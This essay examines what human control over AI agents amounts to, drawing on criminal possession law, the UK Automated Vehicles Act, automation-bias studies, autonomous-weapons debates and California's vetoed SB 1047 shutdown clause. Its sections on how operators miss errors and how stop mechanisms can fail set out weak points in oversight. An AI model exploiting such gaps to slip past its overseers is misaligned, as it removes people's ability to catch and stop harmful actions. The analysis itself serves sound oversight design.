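A manager at the freight company could be wilfully blind. Suppose a garage tells him that the agent has twice ordered the wrong brake pads. He could search the logs for other mistakes, but he chooses not to because a full check would delay a contract. If a lorry with the wrong pads later hits someone, it seems fair to treat him as though he had known, because otherwise the company would benefit from finding out less.

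However, treating him as though he knew does not stop the lorries, because he still doesn't know which ones have the wrong pads. A rule meant to prevent the accident has to require that somebody actually knows.

### Drivers who hand over the accelerator

Courts have said less about people who let a machine do part of a job, but American drivers have raised the question in a few speeding cases. Milton Packin had his car's cruise control repaired one morning, then set it at 50 miles per hour and did not look at the speedometer again. He said that the car "took off", and police radar clocked it at 69 in a 50 zone. He argued in his defence that the cruise control had been driving.

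In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey appeal court held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it and cannot escape a legal duty by delegating the task to a machine. The court distinguished a Minnesota case in which a driver's brakes failed without warning at a flashing red light. That driver had no chance to correct the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake".

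In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld the conviction of Keith Baker for driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. Baker said that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had pressed the off button, pressed the coast button and tapped the brakes, but none of these had worked immediately. The trial court refused to hear this evidence and fined him ten dollars. Kansas law defined a driver partly by "actual physical control" of a vehicle. Baker argued that he had not had this control, but the Court of Appeals found no merit in the argument.

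They accepted that an unforeseen event which Baker had not caused and could not prevent would have been a defence. A sudden failure of the brakes or throttle might qualify, since these are essential parts of a car. But Baker had voluntarily delegated part of the driving by switching on the cruise control. They also noted that he had managed to stop when the police told him to.

For anyone on the road ahead, a stuck cruise control is not much different from a stuck throttle, since in both cases the car speeds up while the driver presses things that do not work. But Baker chose to use the cruise control, which is a reason to hold him responsible, though not evidence that he could control the car. Both courts were applying speeding laws that did not require intent, and they had good reason to stop drivers from blaming their equipment. Their reasoning supports a rule that a company remains answerable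 for what its AI agent does, but not a finding that the company could have stopped the agent. *Packin* comes closer to supporting such a finding, because the judges relied on the fact that the brake worked.

Delegation can also make a person slower to intervene. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cruise Control May Prevent Speeding, But Slow Reaction Times* describes research by Mark Vollrath, Susanne Schleicher and Christhard Gelau, who found that cruise control both helped and harmed driving safety. A driver who relies on it may keep to the speed limit better but react later when something goes wrong, and the law holds that driver to the same duty as without it.

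### When nobody is driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats these matters more carefully, because Parliament had to decide when the person in the front seat stops being the driver. Section 1 defines "control" narrowly, as control of the motion of the vehicle. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment, not an individual, is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

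Control and monitoring are therefore separate. If a car steers itself while a person watches the road, ready to grab the wheel, the equipment may be controlling the car, but the car is not travelling autonomously. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), add that a vehicle is not capable of autonomous travel if somebody has to monitor it to keep it safe or legal. Packin's car would fail that test because cruise control does not monitor anything.

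London's first robotaxis would fail it too. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026, in what Wayve called the country's first autonomous ride-hailing service. The cars have private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A separate permit scheme, open since May, allows trials without a driver, but no operator in London had completed its first stage.

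The Act also distinguishes between having control and being able to take it. Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the vehicle and "in position to exercise control" of it but is not controlling it. Parliament decided that this person does not have control, although someone used to the law of possession might say that they have it and are not using it. The Act gives them immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself. They still count as the driver for other purposes, so the Act can assign them legal duties without treating them as in control.

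The immunity has several exceptions, including unpaid tolls and some cases of deliberate tampering with the car's equipment. The exception that matters most for control applies once the car has asked the person to take over and the time to respond has run out. The request is a "transition demand", and the interval after it is the "transition period". Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, where the rules require a car to be able to make such a demand, ministers must set requirements designed to secure the following, as far as is reasonably practicable:

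- Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge, including a person with a disability, can perceive the demand.
- The transition period is long enough for the person to get ready and take over.
- The car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime.
- The car gives a further signal when the period ends.
- The car copes safely if nobody takes over.

This is an improvement on most definitions of control over AI, which leave out timing. The Act does not fix a number of seconds, but an inspector could measure the period for a given car and check whether ordinary people take over within it. The arrangement also allows for some people failing to take over, and the car has to be safe when they do.

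The scheme for authorising such cars is untried. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. That statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

Much of the scheme would apply to the freight company's control room. Under the approach in the explanatory notes, the company would have to choose between describing its agent as autonomous and describing it as closely supervised, though it may want to use the first description when selling the service and the second when an inspector visits. If the agent is safe only because the operator watches it, the watching is part of the safety system, and somebody should find out how well it works.

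### Whether overseers notice errors

Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of this bias.

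Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong.

| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
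|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large effects. All of the readers were doctors who could check the machine's advice against the image and were free to overrule it. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison is between good and bad advice, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. A real product would probably be wrong less often than twelve times in forty, and it is unclear whether rarer mistakes would be easier or harder to catch.

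*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a larger experiment that did include a baseline without AI support. In this simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. An overseer is hardly a safeguard in cases where the AI leads her to do worse than she would have done alone, though the gains from correct support show why hospitals want the tool.

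Agents are harder to supervise than a program that suggests one rating, because they take many steps and any step can contain a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. With a standard display, which listed the agent's steps along with summaries, participants missed small but important errors. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Operators' own reports of whether an interface helps can therefore be misleading.

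People may also fail to notice that they are paying less attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of twelve people's everyday use of AI, found that participants could describe having supervised an AI less closely but often had not noticed at the time. The study was small and relied on participants' memories, but it suggests that an inspector should not rely on operators' own reports of how carefully they watch.

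Evidence from real work is valuable because most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed one human working with a team of AI agents on three X-ray experiments. The human detected 12% of the errors that one group of agents introduced in each of the first two experiments, and 26% in the third. Other agents also looked for mistakes and caught some of the rest, and the count excludes errors that nobody noticed. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs. The human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense, and hardly ever fixed the errors.

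That result is more encouraging than the mammogram study's. The human caught a minority of the errors, but these seem to have included some that the agents were badly placed to see. Both studies show that a person's presence at the controls is poor evidence that errors will be caught, though neither shows that human oversight is worthless.

### Nine seconds an order

Suppose the freight company decides that a stop button is not enough and requires its operator to approve every order before it goes out. On a busy night the agent produces 400 orders an hour, so she has nine seconds for each if she works without interruption.

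In nine seconds, the operator can read a line of text and press a key. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, because she has to look up the depot's stock and the last delivery, she can check 40 orders an hour and must approve the other 360 unread. If one order in a hundred is bad, 32 of the 3,200 orders the agent produces in an eight-hour shift will be bad. If she chooses which orders to check at random, she will check about three of the bad ones and approve the other 29. That assumes she recognises every fault she sees, which the radiologists did not. To check every order properly, the company would need ten operators on duty at once.

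In *Warner*, a great deal depended on whether the holder had a right to open the parcel and a reasonable opportunity to do so. The operator has the right, and she has an opportunity to open any one order but not all of them. An uninformed operator is therefore much like a man who does not know what is in the box, except that Warner had a single box and could have opened it, while she receives a new order every nine seconds at a rate her employer chose. If she approves orders unread, it seems wrong to call her wilfully blind. That description fits whoever set the rate without working out whether she could read every order.

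Military operators can have even less time. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) examines air-defence systems, which by one estimate 89 states operate. The person who authorises or vetoes an attack often has only a couple of seconds to decide. Automation has also left operators with little to do until they suddenly have to act, and made the systems harder to understand. According to Bode, such difficulties contributed to failures that brought down civilian airliners and killed soldiers on the operators' own side. In all of these systems, a human formally had a role in the decision.

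Slowing everything down also has drawbacks. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using one, because the user becomes "more of a maintainer of AI". For agents that plan and act over a long task, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of each action impossible by construction. It recommends managing the workload so that people have time to deliberate, asking them for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. The freight company could adopt all of these, though writing a reason would take several times longer than the nine seconds.

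### How much an operator needs to know

A good reply to all this is that no one could meet a requirement to understand every output. Engineers cannot fully explain why a large model produced one answer and not another, and people safely use many things they cannot explain. A lorry driver needs to know the lorry's stopping distance, that rain increases it, and what a failing brake feels like, but she need not understand the chemistry of brake fluid. On this view, an operator has enough knowledge if she knows what the agent is for, where its limits are, how it normally behaves and what to do when it behaves differently.

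The possession cases support this reply up to a point. Lord Pearce did not require knowledge of a thing's qualities, and Lord Justice Irwin accepted that no one could know everything on their phone. Both judges required only what a person of ordinary ability could manage.

The experiments also give some support, because explaining each output has not worked very well. The review that describes the study of 223 professionals reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and showing the doctors more of the model's reasoning did not restore it. If the extra text does not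 help, requiring it for every order would waste the operator's time.

Knowing the limits would let the company reorganise the work. Software could pass routine orders automatically and send the operator only the 40 strangest each hour, giving her 90 seconds for each. If the filter picked out three of every four bad orders, she would have a fair chance of stopping about three an hour, whereas random checks would have found fewer than one. The company would also have to admit that no human approved the other 360, but that seems better than recording 400 approvals without showing how little each one meant.

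This knowledge helps only with errors that look unusual. An order for 20,000 litres stands out at a depot that never takes more than 2,000, but an order for the right amount of the wrong grade of fuel does not. The second kind of error resembles the small but serious ones that participants overlooked when checking an agent's work. The operator's sense of what is normal may even give her a reason to let such an order through.

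So the reply answers a demand for complete understanding, but it does not show that any particular operator knows enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a more useful approach, in which catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The freight company could test all three on an ordinary night by slipping twenty faulty orders in among the real ones and counting how many the operator stops. A block further down the line would keep the faulty orders from reaching a supplier. Some of them would have to look like a normal Tuesday's fuel order.

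## Control at a distance through power and intent

An operator who recognises a bad order still has to be able to stop it, and she may be at home with a phone when it goes out. Criminal courts address a similar distance between a person and a thing through the doctrine of constructive possession, which in US federal law requires the power and intent to control the thing. The leading case, *Henderson v. United States*, concerned guns that their owner had surrendered and could not legally have back.

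### Choosing who gets the guns

Tony Henderson was a US Border Patrol agent when the federal government charged him with distributing marijuana. A magistrate judge made him surrender his firearms as a condition of bail, and the FBI took custody of them. He then pleaded guilty to a felony. Federal law forbids felons to possess guns but not to own them, so when Henderson left prison he still owned the firearms but could not legally possess them. He asked the FBI to hand them to Robert Rosier, a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused because it thought the transfer would amount to constructive possession by Henderson. Two lower courts agreed and also rejected his alternative request that the guns go to his wife.

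In the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that Henderson could not pass the guns to someone who would let him use them or who would follow his instructions about them. The government also argued that a felon controls his guns merely by choosing who receives them, because that choice determines who will have access to them next. It made an exception for guns that go to a licensed dealer or anyone else who will sell them on the open market, since the felon then has no say in where they end up.

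Kagan rejected this theory by tracing what would happen to the guns. They would sit in an evidence vault until FBI agents delivered them, and the buyer alone would decide where to keep them, when to lend them and how to use them. Henderson would only name a buyer for a court to approve. Kagan called this a "naked right of alienation", meaning the capacity to sell or give away a thing without controlling it. She also thought the government's exception undermined its argument, because a felon who picks a dealer also chooses the first recipient. And although Congress passed the ban to keep guns away from felons, the government's reading would have stopped Henderson from selling his to someone halfway around the world or donating them to the police.

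Kagan's test is whether the felon will be able to use the guns or direct their use after the transfer, so a judge has to predict how the recipient will behave. Kagan suggested asking the recipient to promise to keep the guns away from the felon and to acknowledge that letting him use them would be aiding a crime. She accepted that a promise might not be enough, and cited a Montana case in which the trial court had not believed the assurances of a felon's parents. An AI inspector has an easier job in this respect, because she can ask someone to stop the system and see whether it stops.

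### Puppets and puppeteers

Kagan took her phrase about puppets and puppeteers from O'Brien (2006), in *United States v. Al-Rekabi*. In February 2002 a twelve-year-old boy in Salt Lake City and a friend stole a pistol from a parked vehicle. The boy's older brother, Haydar Al-Rekabi, who was on probation and could not have a gun, found out about the theft. Witnesses disagreed about nearly everything that followed, including whether Al-Rekabi ever held the pistol. But when police came to the family's house looking for it three days later, Al-Rekabi's mother and another brother, Mohammed, phoned him. Mohammed said Al-Rekabi told him a friend would ring with an address. The friend rang, Mohammed went out alone, and by one officer's account he returned with the loaded pistol within seven to ten minutes.

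If Mohammed's account is right, Al-Rekabi controlled the pistol by telephone. The trial judge had told the jury that constructive possession required a "right to exercise physical control", and the jurors asked whether being able to have another person move the pistol would count. O'Brien thought their question was central. He held that constructive possession depends on "the ability to control the object", not on a right to control it. Al-Rekabi's conviction stood because the mistaken instruction had only made the prosecution's task harder.

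A person controls a thing through other people only while they do as he says. If the friend had decided to keep the pistol, Al-Rekabi's message would have been only a request. The freight company's operator would be in a similar position if she could stop the agent only by ringing the developer's support desk. She has power over the agent through the support staff if they have to act on her word, but not if they can open a ticket and wait for her manager to confirm it in the morning, even if her contract says that she is in charge.

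O'Brien's view is hard to reconcile with Judge Mannheimer's example of the children who can reach the family's beer but have no authority over it. A safety rule has to put ability first, but a test of ability alone would count too many people as having control. A thief with a stolen password can stop the agent, and nobody would accept that as evidence that the company controls it.

### When knowing and being able were enough

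O'Brien also held that the prosecution did not have to prove intent. In the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah, New Mexico and four other states, a "knowing ability to control" was sufficient. The result could be harsh, as McMurray (2008), in *Hands off the Gun*, shows with the case of Ben Cecala. (McMurray worked for the public defender's office that had represented Cecala, though not on his case.)

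In September 2006 Cecala left his brother's funeral in a friend's car, heading for the cemetery. US marshals stopped the car minutes later and found a pistol where his feet had been. Witnesses from the funeral said he could not have had a gun on him there, and the one usable fingerprint on the pistol was not his. But an officer said Cecala had moved as though putting something on the floor. Cecala, who had an earlier felony conviction, pleaded guilty. His plea agreement said he was guilty because he knew the gun was near his feet and "had access to it". He received a 46-month sentence.

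McMurray counted ten other federal circuits that required an intention to control the thing as well as the power to do so. The Tenth Circuit joined them after *Henderson*, when Lucero (2016) decided *United States v. Little*. A burglar had taken seven guns from a shop in Lovington, New Mexico, in October 2011. Police found two of them in the six-by-eight-foot well house that Cody Little rented nearby, one in a duffel bag on his bed and the other underneath. The trial judge told the jury that Little possessed the guns if he knowingly had the power to control them. Lucero held that this was no longer enough, because *Henderson* required both power and intent.

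The prosecution replied that the jury had heard about intent anyway, because another instruction defined "knowingly" as "voluntarily and intentionally". Lucero answered with the example of a felon who agrees to watch his neighbour's house, accepts a key, and knows that the neighbour keeps a gun in the bedroom. The felon has intentionally acquired the power to control the gun, but he does not possess it unless he also intends to use that power.

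This did not help Little, because Lucero thought the evidence would have compelled a reasonable jury to find intent. Little had put a lock on the door at around the time of the burglary, and he had spent at least seven and a half minutes in that tiny room with the guns while police talked to people outside. According to his landlady, when she told him that the police had seized two guns, he asked whether they had found only two. So although intent is a separate element, judges and juries often infer it from the same facts that show power. The mistake in the instruction has also recurred. In *United States v. Xiong*, Baldock (2021) reviewed an Oklahoma trial in which the judge had left out intent, and the prosecutors conceded that this was an obvious error. The conviction survived because the defendant had not objected at the trial and could not show that the right instruction would probably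 have changed the verdict.

The concrete evidence of power in *Xiong* was the position of the guns, which showed who could have used them, regardless of who had put them there. Police arrested Veng Xiong in the passenger seat of his Buick. A rifle stood upside down between that seat and the centre console, with its grip pointing up. A shotgun lay behind the driver's seat, but its handle faced the passenger side, and an officer testified that the driver would have struggled to reach it without getting out.

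### Power and intent in a control room

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of power is a working ability to direct, change or stop it. A person can have only part of this ability. The freight company's operator, for example, might have a phone app that halts the agent but does not let her change its instructions. If halting it would also strand thirty lorries already on the road, she will hesitate to use the app, though she would readily correct a single order.

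An inspector can check each of these abilities by asking the operator to use them on an ordinary night, from wherever she would normally be. A login is weak evidence by itself. The password may have expired, her house may have no signal, or the stop command may wait in a queue until the agent finishes its current task. The inspector should time the exercise until the agent stops. Seven to ten minutes was quick enough to recover a pistol that somebody was keeping for Al-Rekabi, but would be too slow to stop an agent that sends out a lorry every two minutes.

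The equivalent of intent is that somebody has accepted the task of using the ability. An engineer at the developer who can cut off any customer's access to the model could stop the freight company's agent in seconds. But nobody has asked her to watch it, and she does not know what a normal night of fuel orders looks like. She is like the neighbour with the key. Under the Tenth Circuit's old test, knowledge and access would have been enough, so the company could have satisfied an inspector by listing her and everyone else with a suitable password. Requiring intent, which protects bystanders from conviction in possession cases, would also protect the public here by preventing the company from counting these people as safeguards.

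A felon's intent in possession law only loosely resembles an operator's intent. The felon's is an intention to exercise control over a gun, which he is unlikely to write down, so a jury has to infer it from evidence such as locks and remarks. An operator's intent is a commitment to someone else, so the company can get it in writing. It can record her name on a rota, when she took over from the last operator, and the conditions under which she has agreed to stop the agent.

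Such records are easy to inspect, but they prove only that the operator accepted the job. Someone who signs in at ten and falls asleep at eleven still has a perfect record. A surprise drill would be better evidence, such as a false alarm at three in the morning, timed until the agent stops. If the agent does not stop, the company has to find out whether the operator tried and failed or never tried, because a faster stop button will not help if the operator was asleep.

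### Limits set in advance

This approach to power assumes somebody can act while the system is running. Wood (2026) disputes that assumption in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that selects and attacks targets, even when they can no longer guide or recall it. He accepts that such a weapon is "utterly outside of human control" while it operates. In his view, the control lies in the limits people choose beforehand.

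Some of the limits are physical. A weapon that can travel only five miles is no danger to a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot flatten a tall building. Other limits concern when and where the commander uses the weapon. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and so cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. If the commander wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and the weapon does that, Wood regards the weapon as extending the commander's will.

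He contrasts such weapons with systems onto which people offload their will. Wood thinks an officer who simply defers to a program that recommends targets controls nothing, even though the program may look safer because a human makes the final decision. He also objects to Article 36's demand for human control over each individual attack, which he calls a ban in disguise. The demand would rule out anti-missile defences that already work without a human in the loop.

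*Henderson* gives this argument some support. Everyone in that case agreed that a felon keeps control of his guns if he gives them to a friend who will follow his instructions about their use. A machine that reliably keeps to its limits is rather like that friend. However, a felon who has told his friend to use the guns on Friday can cancel the instruction on Thursday. Wood's commander can direct the weapon but cannot change or stop it after launch. This matters more when more could change in the meantime, so it matters less for a weapon that spends an hour over empty desert than for a system that dispatches lorries for a month.

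The freight company could still use limits to cover the hours when its operator is slow or absent. It could cap the number of lorries and the amount the agent can spend, and have the agent shut down at six every morning. Such limits are most convincing when something other than the agent enforces them. If the bank declines any fuel payment above £5,000, the cap will hold even when the agent malfunctions. An instruction to the agent to stay below £5,000 gives much less assurance. An inspector can tell the two arrangements apart by having the agent attempt a payment of £5,001.

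Wood's argument applies only if users understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do. He also assumes that they act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. He separates control of a tool from control of the outcome. Someone who fires blindly into the air does not control where the bullets land, but Wood says that he clearly has meaningful control over his gun and is using it with gross negligence. This is a sensible view of blame, though it does not protect the people the bullets might hit.

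General-purpose agents also fit the argument less well than anti-tank weapons do. A commander can roughly list what the weapon can attack, but an agent with a web browser and a company credit card can do many things nobody thought to list, so the limits have to be on what it can access and spend.

### The freedom not to act

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) worry even about a machine that obeys its limits perfectly. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. But those laws only permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets and never oblige them to. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, but he held his fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot,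 but said that he held back partly because of the trousers. An autonomous weapon might use all the force that the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore want a human to be able to intervene at some point during each attack.

Wood could reply that a merciful commander can set narrower limits than the law requires. That would cover the kinds of mercy a commander can foresee, but it is hard to imagine anyone programming an exception for a soldier holding up his trousers.

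Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the suffering in war, that could outweigh their objection. They also concede that the objection would weaken if a weapon could imitate human restraint, although they see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

They disagree with Wood about programs that recommend targets. An officer who receives a recommendation can still refuse it, and they consider this formal ability to choose enough for their purposes. They point out that the law holds soldiers responsible even for decisions made under enormous pressure. They also describe the evidence on deference to AI as mixed, since people in some experiments trusted an AI system less than a trained human.

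The mammogram study supports Wood, since its radiologists were free to overrule the suggested ratings and still did much worse when those ratings were wrong. But Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned with human dignity, including the target's hope that the person with the gun might relent, and error rates do not measure that. They disagree with Wood about whether control requires someone who can still say no at the end, and governments negotiating over autonomous weapons are divided on a similar question.

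Dispatching lorries is very different from killing people, but there too the rules can permit something a person shouldn't do. The freight company's agent might send a driver out for two more hours because the law on driving time allows it. A human dispatcher who learned that the driver's father had died that morning could send him home. If the company relies on limits alone, it should expect the agent to do anything they permit. This is a reason to keep a person who can refuse, even if she catches fewer than half of the agent's mistakes.

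### Publishing a model's weights

Wood's commander knows roughly where the weapon is going, but a developer that publishes a model with open weights (the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run) does not know even roughly where the model will go. Although the developer decided how to train the model and chose to release it, once strangers have copies, the developer cannot tell them what to do with the model, repair their copies or switch them off. On the reasoning in *Henderson*, the developer has disposed of the copies and does not control them.

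The government's losing theory in *Henderson* would probably lead to the same answer. The government argued that Henderson would control his guns by choosing Rosier to receive them. But a developer that publishes weights doesn't choose who receives them. Publishing weights is closer to a sale on the open market, which the government accepted would leave a felon without control.

A licence that forbids harmful uses gives the developer a right to complain, and perhaps to sue, but O'Brien said that a right to control was beside the point. The developer has a better claim to control if it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which sets a limit in advance. However, the people this limit is meant to restrain may be able to remove it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and if they train it out of refusing, the developer no longer has any influence over that behaviour.

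If Rosier takes the guns, Henderson no longer has a stake in them, but a developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its own copy and controls that copy as fully as before. A rule about the developer's control therefore has to refer to particular copies rather than to "the model". Whoever runs the computers a copy is on has most of the power over it. If the freight company ran an open model on its own servers, its staff could shut the agent down without anyone's help, but the developer could not shut it down if they failed to.

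A hosted model is different because the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers only send requests to it. The developer can replace the model overnight, refuse a customer or close the service, so it has power over the copy that the freight company uses. Whether it also has intent depends on what it has agreed to do. The developer may have staff who look for customers trying to build weapons, but may never have agreed to check any customer's fuel orders.

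### California's shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, drew a similar line. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some models made by training those further. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, stopping the model if it was "controlled by a developer", and stopping all derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill counted even unmodified copies as derivatives, but the developer would not have needed the ability to shut down a copy it did not control, such as one on a stranger's server.

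Legislators gradually narrowed this duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, summarised a version that limited the duty to what developers controlled for derivatives, but not for the original model. The committee nevertheless read the duty as covering only models that developers "themselves control", and assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The text that both chambers passed in August applied the limit to the original model as well. The June version would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. This made sense because an operator can stop the training even if the developer will not.

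Limiting the shutdown duty was reasonable, since a developer could have met a duty to switch off every copy in the world only by never publishing the model's weights. But the bill did not define "controlled" or set a time limit for "promptly". A developer might have given a copy to a partner company that ran it on its own servers and usually did what the developer asked. *Henderson* suggests deciding such a case by asking whether the developer can still use that copy or direct its use. The copy is within the developer's control if the partner would shut it down on the developer's instruction, but not if the partner would only consider the request.

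If a duty covers only controlled copies, a developer can escape it by giving the model away. The bill addressed this by separately banning developers from making a model available to the public if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would have had to consider the danger while it could still withhold the weights. Under Kagan's approach to Henderson's guns, a judge likewise examines the buyer before approving the transfer.

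Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He warned that it might give people a "false sense of security" about how far they controlled the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He objected that it applied only to large and expensive models and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. The bill would not have covered a cheap model that managed a hospital's drug supplies. His criticism of the bill's scope is fair, but a law about smaller systems would still have to separate the copies a developer can switch off from the copies it cannot.

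## Control shared among several people

Both the developer that hosts a model and the company that uses an agent running on it can cut the agent off. Courts face a similar situation when police find drugs in a shared flat that nobody was holding but several people could have picked up. A court may convict a flatmate who had nothing to do with the drugs, or acquit everyone because each could blame somebody else. People who supervise an AI agent together may also leave responsibility to each other, before an accident as well as after it.

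### Knowledge, consent and a measure of control

Section 4(3) of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2003) defines all the forms of possession. A person possesses a thing if he has it in his "personal possession", the Canadian term for actual possession. He also possesses it if he knowingly has it in another person's custody, or has it in any place for his own or somebody else's use or benefit. Canadian courts call both of these constructive possession. The subsection's last paragraph covers joint possession. If one of two or more people has a thing "with the knowledge and consent of the rest", the law treats all of them as possessing it.

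That paragraph does not mention control. Read literally, it would cover anyone who knew about a thing and agreed to someone else having it. The Supreme Court of Canada required more in *R v Terrence*, a case that *Issues of Interest* (Post, 1983) summarised for police officers. Terrence was seventeen when a friend invited him for a ride in what the friend said was his brother-in-law's car. The car had in fact been stolen from a garage that evening. The ride ended at a police roadblock after a chase, and Terrence escaped on foot.

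The trial judge "utterly disbelieved" Terrence's claim that he had not known the car was stolen. He also reasoned that Terrence in a sense controlled the car, because the driver controlled it with Terrence's knowledge and consent. The Ontario Court of Appeal found that the essential measure of control was missing, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. Joint possession therefore requires each person to have some control, as well as knowledge and consent.

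In *R. v. Samardzich* (1991), a case about counterfeit money, the British Columbia Court of Appeal held that knowledge and consent "do not exist without some measure of control", and that mere acquiescence is not enough. This makes sense because people can only consent to something they could have refused. A passenger in a speeding car, for example, cannot refuse the driver permission to have the car.

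A measure of control can be small. In *R. v. Mohamad* (2004), the Court of Appeal for Ontario defined it as power or authority over the object, whether or not the person uses that power or authority. Hassan Mohamad had left his briefcase in a stolen van at a used-car business run by Potros Jebo. In the briefcase, police found papers from Jebo's business and counterfeit identification plates, one of which matched a stolen truck on the premises. Jebo had actual possession of both vehicles, but the evidence of a joint enterprise was enough to show that Mohamad possessed them too.

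People can have this kind of control even when they work for somebody else. In *R. v. St John* (2023), heard by the Court of Appeal of New Brunswick, Michael St John was driving a van for a man who had no driving licence and was "more of a boss" than a friend. Police stopped the van and found 310,600 unstamped cigarettes. The trial judge decided that St John knew what he was carrying or was wilfully blind to it, but that as an employee he had no control over it. The appeal court called this a legal error and convicted him of possession. His lawyer had argued that stopping the van and confronting his boss could have been dangerous, but the court answered that someone who knows he is taking part in an offence has to get out of it, "regardless of how impractical or difficult doing so may be".

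That is a reasonable demand to make of a smuggler, but employees may not meet it. The freight company's operator works for a manager who wants the lorries to leave on time. If the operator expects to lose her job for stopping the agent by mistake, she has control in the sense that St John had it, and she will probably be just as reluctant to use it. An inspector should therefore find out what happened to the last operator who stopped the agent unnecessarily.

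### Cars and homes with several occupants

American courts have had to decide how much they can infer from a person's presence near a thing. In one case, police officers in Washington, D.C. saw a Honda stopped in the middle of a street. Baltazar Rivas got out of the front passenger seat and went to talk to a man on the pavement. The officers found two bags of crack cocaine in plain view in the console between the front seats. A jury convicted both Rivas and Jose Melgar, the car's owner and driver.

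In *Rivas v. United States* (2001), the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed Rivas's conviction. The judges accepted that he knew about the cocaine and could have reached it. But constructive possession also required an intention to control it, and the prosecution had no evidence of how long he had been in the car or what he had been doing there. The judges thought a jury might reasonably find it more likely than not that Rivas shared possession with Melgar, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

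Earlier decisions of the same court had suggested that prosecutors needed less evidence in a car than in a building, because everything in a car is within reach. Rivas's lawyers argued that nearness might be weaker evidence in a car, because a passenger cannot move away from whatever the driver has left on the console, and people accept lifts from acquaintances they would never invite home. The court abandoned the special rule for cars. It required "something more" than knowledge and nearness, such as an attempt to hide the drugs, an incriminating remark or evidence of a joint drug business. This extra evidence can be fairly slight. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals later applied this rule in favour of a man whom police had seen "just sitting" in the back of a car near drugs.

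Similar reasoning applies to guns in a shared home. In *United States v. Williams* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, said that being a home's only occupant may be enough to establish control over what is inside. If several people occupy the home, the evidence must also support a plausible inference that a particular person knew about the item and had access to it.

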